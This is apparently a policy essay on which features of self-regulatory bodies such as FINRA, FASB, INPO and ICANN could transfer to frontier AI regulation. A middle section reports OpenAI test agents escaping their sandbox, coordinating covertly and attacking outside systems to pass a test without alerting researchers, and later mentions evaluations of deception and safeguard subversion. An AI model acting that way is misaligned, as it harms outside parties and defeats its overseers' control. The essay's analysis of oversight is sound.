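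Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. More surprisingly, they were also more likely to do so when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. This need not contradict the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, in which the threat is what makes an SRO strict. The model is about the rules an SRO chooses, while Short and Toffel measured how seriously individual plants took their commitments. A company that commits under threat of a penalty may only want the regulator to go away. Regular inspection of the whole industry, by contrast, makes compliance worthwhile and reassures honest companies that their rivals are not gaining by cheating. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

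### Compulsory membership and chokepoints

In 1990, about 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies in the chemical industry belonged to Responsible Care. They were mostly the big ones and owned about a third of the plants. A company that disliked the program could stay out or leave, whereas a brokerage that dislikes a FINRA rule cannot resign and still deal with the public.

The law can also make the rules compulsory without requiring membership. Companies do not belong to FASB, and NERC's standards bind the owners and operators of the main grid whether or not they are members. INPO got the same result without a law, with help from the utilities' insurer.

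Compulsory membership did not protect investors at the NASD, where the dealers who kept spreads wide were members. When membership is compulsory, a captured rule applies to every firm, and rivals who want to offer better terms cannot operate outside the body. That is a good reason to require a supervising agency.

Insurance cover, a license to deal with the public and a place in the root zone are chokepoints, things that a company needs to do business and that somebody else controls. ICANN's is the strongest, and it was enough to end the sale of the .org registry. But ICANN had the same control over .org in 2019, when it removed the price limit despite the public's objections. So a chokepoint that makes companies obey a private body doesn't also make that body answer to the public. Something else has to do that, and in the .org sale it was probably California's attorney general.

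The Accounting Principles Board had no way to make companies follow its opinions once auditors and the SEC declined to enforce them. FASB writes the same kind of document, but companies have to follow its standards because the SEC backs them.

### Boards and budgets

Reformers usually focus first on the board. The case for an independent majority is clearest at the NASD, which got one only after the odd-eighths scandal. Spreads then fell, but the SEC's new order-handling rules, the antitrust settlement and the publicity all came at about the same time, so the new board explains only part of the drop, and nobody knows how much.

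FASB provides better evidence that independence helps. Its full-time members, who have no outside employer to please, twice challenged technology companies over stock options, while the part-time accountants who ran its predecessors often avoided such disputes by allowing several accounting methods. But independence did not stop the board from giving in to Congress when it retreated on stock options in 1994 and loosened the rules for banks in 2009.

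A public majority on the board also has to know what is going on. Part-time directors depend on what the staff bring them, and FINRA's public governors learned how its staff had handled Stanford and Madoff only from a special review, after both frauds had collapsed. INPO, by contrast, has done serious inspections with a board of utility executives. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the public cannot read the inspection reports and has to rely on Rees, a few leaked letters and INPO's own account.

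Compulsory funding has a similar record. FASB had the same guaranteed fee when it held firm on stock options in 2004 and when it gave way to the banks in 2009. The fee meant companies could no longer pressure FASB by withholding donations, but Congress could still threaten its funding. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use the SEC's yearly review of the fee against FASB. This is still an improvement, because a company could withhold a donation quietly, whereas members of Congress had to put their threat in a bill, which failed. The IASB, which still has to ask for its money, has had to listen to the SEC and European governments at once.

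A compulsory fee can still give the payers influence if it grows with their business. ICANN's fee for each domain name and FINRA's charge on its members' gross income both grow this way. A fixed levy would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide the amount.

### What outsiders could check

Most of the failures in these cases were discovered because someone outside the private body had the facts. Two professors could study the Nasdaq dealers because the quotes were public. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law required factories to report their emissions, and they noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Both times, outsiders learned more from data on the members' behavior than from anything the private body published about its own work.

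Publicity about Nasdaq dealers avoiding odd-eighth quotes led some of them to change their quotes within days. But publication alone did little when those with reason to object were scattered or lacked a remedy, as with the .org price limit and FASB's goodwill rules. The value of openness therefore depends on who will read the documents and what they can do about any problems they find.

Secrecy may keep workers candid in individual interviews, as INPO argues, but that is a weaker reason to hide a plant's grades from the people who live near it. NASA's reporting system for pilots protects candor by removing names.

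### Capture by industry and pressure from politicians

Whether a rule change made under pressure counts as capture depends partly on who applied the pressure. Politicians can bend a private body's rules for their own reasons, and this looks like capture from outside when they are also repeating an industry's demands. Both kinds of pressure were present in the 1994 Senate vote against expensing stock options and the 2009 House hearing on fair value. Technology companies wanted the change in the first case and banks in the second, and elected officials made the threats in both.

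Industry and government influence are easier to tell apart in other cases. The Nasdaq convention was purely an industry matter, whereas the US Commerce Department opposed the company behind .xxx, and California's attorney general opposed the companies in the .org sale.

One test of capture is whether the officials ever wanted something the firms did not. Another is what the body would have done if the politicians had stayed silent. FASB had heard all the companies' arguments in 1993 and still went ahead, so it was Congress and the SEC's chairman who changed the outcome.

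Independent directors and a compulsory fee make it harder for companies to get their way, but they give much less protection against politicians, who control both the law that creates the fee and the agency that supervises the body. The SEC's chairman pushed FASB to retreat on stock options in 1994, but the SEC supported FASB on the same issue in 2004. An agency's backstop power can make a private body stricter or more lenient, depending on what the agency wants. DeMarzo and colleagues assumed that the agency wants what customers want.

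Political pressure can supply accountability that a private body otherwise lacks, as when an elected official overrules it. Ordinary people had no other way to stop the .org sale. The form of the pressure helps show whether it does this. When the SEC amends an SRO's rule, it has to give reasons that a court can review, but nobody can appeal advice from the SEC's chairman to FASB or a three-week deadline given at a hearing. INPO seems to have attracted little of this informal pressure, perhaps because outsiders cannot see what it asks of any particular utility.

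### Limits of the comparison

Five bodies, counting FASB and the IASB separately, are too few to separate the effects of seven features. The features also tend to occur together. FINRA has compulsory membership, compulsory fees, a public majority and a supervising agency, so we cannot tell from its record which of them matters most. Congress and the SEC usually strengthened a body after a scandal, so the bodies with the best safeguards tend to have the worst histories, and a simple count would make the safeguards look harmful.

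All five bodies still exist, which is partly why people propose them as models. Private bodies that governments closed or replaced, such as the San Francisco Mining Exchange and the Accounting Principles Board, appear only as background, as do the ordinary agencies that might have done the same job better or worse.

Three of the five bodies are American, and ICANN grew out of a contract with the US government. In the United States, investors can bring class actions, factories have to report their emissions, and newspapers covered two finance professors' work on a billion-dollar scandal. Openness may achieve less in places without such lawsuits, reporting rules and press coverage. The IASB and ICANN, which work across borders, have also had the most trouble saying which government they answer to.

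The studies from outside the five cases draw on more observations, but each is narrow. King and Lenox had data on thousands of plants but warned that their study was still a single case. The plants Short and Toffel studied were all subject to one air-pollution law, and the players in the Prague laboratory experiment never had to work out whether anyone had cheated.

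## Which of those features would work for frontier AI?

FINRA has a hold over brokers because they need permission to deal with the public, INPO's peer pressure worked because utilities feared one another's accidents, and FASB's income is secure because listed companies must file accounts. Those conditions are particular to their industries. Frontier AI has about a dozen developers, some products that anyone can copy, and dangers that nobody measures reliably.

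| Feature | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership and fees | Yes, for American developers | They are few, large and easy to find |
| A board with an independent majority | Yes | Finding experts without ties to developers will be hard |
| Close supervision of each member | Yes | An agency can watch a dozen firms more easily than 3,000 |
| Power to shut a firm out | Needs a substitute | Officials can suspend a model or restrict its hosting, but not recall downloaded copies |
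| An agency that can check the private body's work | Needs a substitute | The federal testing center is small, and tests are immature |
| Public comment | Needs a substitute | Some test questions must stay secret |
| A public record of performance | Needs a substitute | Developers count incidents differently, and miss some |
| Auditors whom the firm hires | Needs a substitute | Developers control the evaluators' access |
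| Shared fate | No, unless a law creates it | One developer's accident may even help its rivals |
| Reform after a failure | Not for the worst risks | Some harm would be permanent |

### Shutting a developer out of the market

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government can take a model off the market. An order to the company was enough because customers use the model through servers that the developer owns or rents.

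Expelling a whole company would be harder. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, the brokerage's customers can move to another firm. Expelling Google or OpenAI would disrupt many businesses, so officials would hesitate, and the company would know it. A threat to suspend one model is smaller and easier to believe.

Thomas would also put pressure on individuals. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who sign off on important tests could need a license from the private body. Like brokers, they would then have something to lose, and the license would give them a professional standing that did not depend on their employer. But an engineer who lost the license could still build models, whereas a barred broker must leave the trade.

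Foreign models that anyone can download are the largest gap. In July a Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which almost equaled the best American models, according to Kahn. Thomas wants cloud companies to refuse uncertified models, and argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be true of software that companies run, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where the fear is that one person could misuse a downloaded copy. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without needing the American market.

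Shutting out foreign models can also make defenders' work harder. Fortune reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, used a Chinese model to fight the July attack on its systems because the guardrails on American models got in its way.

### Can the supervising agency test models itself?

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a threat from government makes a private body stricter, assuming the government agency can recognize misconduct when it investigates. The Commerce Department's testing center is poorly equipped to do that. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned as its director in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such a background would avoid conflicts of interest, but it would also rule out many of the people who know how to test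 these models.

Other agencies have different weaknesses. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise private bodies but lacks the technical staff and security arrangements to test for cyber or biological threats. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has scientists with security clearances, but Thomas says it has no regulatory culture and would see every question as an energy question. A new agency could take years to set up. He would therefore split the Commerce center, turning its testing and coordination work into the new supervisor and leaving standards with Commerce's existing standards agency.

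Money and staff would not settle what to measure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests become useless once models reach the top score, evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards agency.

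A private body for frontier AI would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test score, and say openly that early results are provisional. A small agency could check whether a company ran its tests, kept the records and stopped when a result was bad. FINRA's examiners do much the same with brokers' procedures. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a harmful model. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, also required good practices without setting targets, and King and Lenox found no sign that it reduced pollution.

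### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with unusual political and cultural influence. He concedes that this concentrates power, and would counter it with independent board members, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a small membership would make oversight easier, because the public and the agency could watch every member closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerages.

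Both points are right. Having few members makes it easier to find out what each one is doing, but harder to write rules that are fair to all of them. FINRA's board has ten industry seats for more than 3,000 firms. If a body of a dozen developers had the same board, nearly all of them would have a seat, and the industry governors would often vote on tests for their own companies' next products. An independent majority would therefore matter more than it does at FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time.

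Thomas believes that members would want the rules enforced, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and somebody always gains when a rival has to comply. This failed among the Nasdaq dealers, who all profited from wide spreads and punished any dealer who narrowed one. A month of testing before release would similarly delay every developer, and all of them might prefer a shorter test. A company would push for enforcement mostly when its own model was already on sale and a rival's was waiting.

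Competition also makes it hard to copy INPO's inspection teams, which rely on staff borrowed from other utilities. David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends INPO as a model in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). But he doubts that AI companies will lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets. He would instead hire engineers who are worried about AI safety and pay them well. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which also favors self-regulation, concedes that self-regulation requires companies to collaborate and that AI companies are "wired for competition".

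### Was the Hugging Face attack AI's Three Mile Island?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. More than 1,200 of them escaped the closed test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, they were trying to pass a test they believed they would otherwise fail. None alerted a researcher, and OpenAI noticed only after one of the targets began tracking the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in.

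If AI developers shared a fate as Rees said nuclear operators do, the July attack would have hurt other developers too, and it did affect them somewhat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Five companies besides OpenAI signed the White House accord in September.

OpenAI bore most of the consequences, however. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, calling the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". After Three Mile Island, the NRC had similar reactors shut down, but no American agency appears to have made another developer turn off its agents because of what OpenAI's did.

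Some developers did press for common rules, but they published the best-known proposals before they knew about the attack. Google published its plan in June. Hassabis published his essay on July 14, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. The attack had more influence on what followed. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed that it was planning a standards body with Google and Anthropic. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to a report cited in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

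Victor thinks the incidents so far are probably not enough to produce serious self-regulation. Fierce competition lets a reluctant company hold out, and he worries that the government has lost the ability to intervene credibly. Officials did use the June export controls to force a company to withdraw its models, but those controls followed no published safety rule, and a threat makes a whole industry stricter only if companies can predict what will trigger it.

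Frontier AI companies also compete for customers, whereas most nuclear utilities were local monopolies. A business that no longer trusts OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, so Anthropic may gain from an accident at OpenAI unless the public turns against all AI.

Congress could create some shared fate. An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, would give each developer a financial stake in the others' safety. Private insurance would probably not be enough. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers sells policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial airliner. Cyber insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, mainly by requiring basic measures such as a second login step. He concludes that insurance can discourage the worst practices but is poorly suited to finding the best ones.

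### A record that outsiders can check

A public count of automatic shutdowns made it possible to see whether reactors were improving. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of the times a model got around its controls. Bonta's 80 incidents mean little unless we know how much OpenAI used its agents and how many incidents its rivals had. If one company had 80 incidents in 10 million hours of agent activity and another had 20 in one million hours, the second company's rate would be two and a half times as high.

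A low count of incidents may also mean that a company is not looking for them. OpenAI did not detect the July attack itself, so a record compiled then would have left it out. State laws in California and New York require the largest developers to report serious incidents to state officials. Those reports would be more useful if the laws made companies define an incident the same way, record how much they used their models, and publish the totals, as factories must for toxic chemicals.

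One problem with public comment is that it is slow. FINRA's fraud proposal reached the SEC eight months after the board voted on it. Joseph Hoefer, who supports a FINRA for AI, wrote in the Washington Examiner that frontier AI moves "on a different clock" from ordinary federal rule-making. Thomas would put new rules through comment and agency review within months, but let updates to tests take effect immediately and allow the agency to suspend them later.

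Secrecy is harder to fix, because a published test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help someone make one. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warn that official secrecy tends to expand when nobody defines its limits. A body that could test every company's unreleased models would also be a prime target for foreign spies.

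The public can still discuss which dangers the tests should cover without seeing the questions. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) considers the choice of which dangers to cover the most important one in Google's plan. Google would give cyberattacks and biological weapons a special regulator but leave most everyday harms to existing laws. Gondwe's example is managers who use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may be small and legal, but together they change who holds power at work. A single body need not handle all of these harms, but if developers wrote the list of dangers, they would also decide what the body ignored.

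### Harm that nobody can undo

The older private bodies usually got their safeguards after a failure, such as the odd-eighths affair, Enron's collapse or the 2003 blackout. Investors could at least recover some of their money, and power was restored after the blackout.

Thomas argues that some AI disasters would leave no such second chance. A court would rule too late, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter developers much because they could not afford to pay for a catastrophe. He therefore wants tests before release and a quick way to halt a model.

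A developer can correct some failures by switching off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Wrongly approving an open-weight model is therefore much worse, so such models need the stricter test before release.

Regulators can also learn from near misses, though nobody passed on the warning from Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. The July attack was a similar warning, and outsiders could study it only because OpenAI gave them access.

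### Evaluators whom the developer admits

The White House accord does not define an independent auditor, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, as Desai (2026) points out in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*. One evaluator might even have helped design the controls it was reviewing. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business from stricter qualifications, but her criticism is sound because anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing.

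The Cato Institute defends the accord on this point, arguing that letting companies choose auditors without a government license avoids the usual problems of licensing, and that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise. But it asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", and what would happen to a new developer that had never signed.

OpenAI provided the first real example in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. It admitted four outside groups:

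- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or on their successors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
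- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The evaluators can see material that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that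 it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo's terms for publishing its findings on OpenAI are better, and they give the public much more information than INPO gives people who live near nuclear plants. The blogger thezvi reproduces the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the deal.

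Even with good terms, evaluators may not have enough time. Three outside researchers investigated the July attack and spent six days at OpenAI. METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all during those visits, the three researchers, working eight hours a day, would together have had to get through almost 500 an hour. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and acknowledged that these had much worse judgment than human researchers.

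An evaluator also needs an authority to report problems to. The engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom got results because the NRC could shut the reactors. Under OpenAI's arrangement, an evaluator's main recourse is to publish. Anthropic's draft bill would add a duty to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger.

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is apt because evaluators have so few customers. An evaluator with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Anthropic's draft bill would also let companies pay the evaluators who check them. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill after criticism.

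Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work. Neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what counts as safe, and industry would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions, such as the research organization RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations. Developers would sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. The division makes sense, but finding the neutral money will be hard when Congress gives the government's own testing center only $10 million a year.

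### One release under four designs

Suppose a rule requires further tests before release for any model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A developer's new model scores 74. The further tests take a month and a rival is about to launch, so the developer plans to skip them and release the model on Friday.

In a FINRA-type system, the private body writes the rule and a federal agency approves it. The developer has to submit the score, and the body's examiners can ask for the test records. The body can suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency can go to court if the body does nothing. Thomas describes a case much like this one. The *Alpine* ruling suggests the agency should confirm a suspension quickly, because a private body acting alone may lack the power to bar a company from doing business.

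The weak point is the score, which can vary between runs. If it varies by about four points, a model whose true score is 74 will fall below the limit of 70 about 16 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest result, the chance rises to 40 percent. An AI body would have to run the test itself or see every run to avoid relying on the developer's word, as FINRA's examiners relied on Madoff's.

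Under a **FASB-type design**, a private board writes the testing standard and the agency recognizes it in advance. An auditor checks the developer's safety report, sees that the further tests are missing and refuses to approve it. The board cannot punish anyone, so the agency or a court has to act. If audits are annual, the model may have been on sale for months by then. A company can correct last year's accounts, but it can't withdraw information its model has already given to a user. This design would need a law against releasing such a model without the auditor's approval, and the developer would be paying the auditor.

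Under an INPO-type system, the developers' own institute would write the standard, which might be stricter than the law. A visiting team would discover a breach at its next inspection, or sooner if an employee reported it. The institute's president would call the company's chief executive, give the company a bad grade and tell the other chief executives. None of this would stop the company from releasing the model, just as INPO's worst grade did not stop Peach Bottom from operating. The institute could warn the government, but no federal agency has a standing power over AI models like the NRC's power over reactors. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would have the same problem.

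In an **ICANN-type** system, the private body would write its rule into contracts with cloud companies, which would agree to host only models it had certified. The host would discover a missing certificate on the day the developer tried to upload the model, and would refuse it. This is the fastest of the four types and needs no new regulator, but it has large gaps. Google develops models and owns the data centers that run them, so it would be policing itself. Competing cloud companies that refused a customer together could face an antitrust case. A developer could also avoid needing a host by publishing the model for anyone to download. If the body wrongly issued a certificate, the public might have to challenge it through something like ICANN's reviews, one of which took nearly three years.

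Only the FINRA type gives a public authority a direct way to stop the release, and it depends on someone other than the developer knowing the model's score. Adding ICANN's chokepoint would make it stronger, and Thomas's proposal would do this for foreign models by making cloud companies check that those models are approved. None of the four would control a model during internal use unless the rule covered that use, as Thomas's would. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped them.

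### Critics and replies

Some critics accept a private body, but only in a small role. Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, writes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that policymakers must not lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote his conclusion that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". They add that FINRA works only because it rests on almost a century of securities law and the SEC's oversight. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that oversight.

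Thomas would agree that an agency and a statute are needed. The disagreement is about the underlying law. FINRA enforces acts of Congress on fraud and honest dealing as well as its own rules, and no comparable federal law sets out AI developers' duties to the public. If Congress created only a private body and its supervisor, the body would decide questions for AI developers that Congress settled for brokers in the 1930s. That is a good reason to put the main duties, such as testing for biological risk and reporting incidents, in the statute.

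The charge that established companies want protection from newcomers is harder to judge. Kahn quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying with safety rules would not keep anyone out. He is probably right about cost. If testing cost $20 million and training cost $2 billion, testing would add 1 percent to the training cost.

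Rules can favor established companies in other ways, though. A test may suit the method the largest developers use, and a month's delay hurts a newcomer trying to win customers more than a company that already has them. Thomas relies on public comment and the agency to catch such rules. The Cato Institute notes that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, which may become the standard that courts expect everyone to meet. But Altman and Musk praised Hassabis's idea while Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a national regulator, and that disagreement is hard to reconcile with a simple plan by big companies to keep small ones out.

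On capture in general, Thomas argues that technology companies already lobby privately over policy, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal, public process. FASB's history suggests that companies would use both routes, as they did over stock options.

Gondwe objects to the purpose Google proposes for the body, which is to balance safety against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that instruction would find it hard to delay a model because the evidence was incomplete, since any delay could look like helping China. He would require a public-interest majority on the board, funding fixed by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on moving between the regulator and the companies. FINRA already has versions of the first two, but they would not help much if the law required the board to favor speed.

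Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory. The history of the power grid supports his view, since its reliability rules became compulsory only after the 2003 blackout.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency pay high salaries, charge the industry for its work, skip some of the usual procedure and put industry experts on its committees. This weakens the case for any private body. He replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these advantages, and has repeatedly given them to supervised private bodies. But Congress has given agencies some of them separately, such as higher pay at the SEC and industry fees at the NRC. So the argument for a FINRA for AI depends partly on a guess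 about which kind of regulator Congress would be willing to fund properly.
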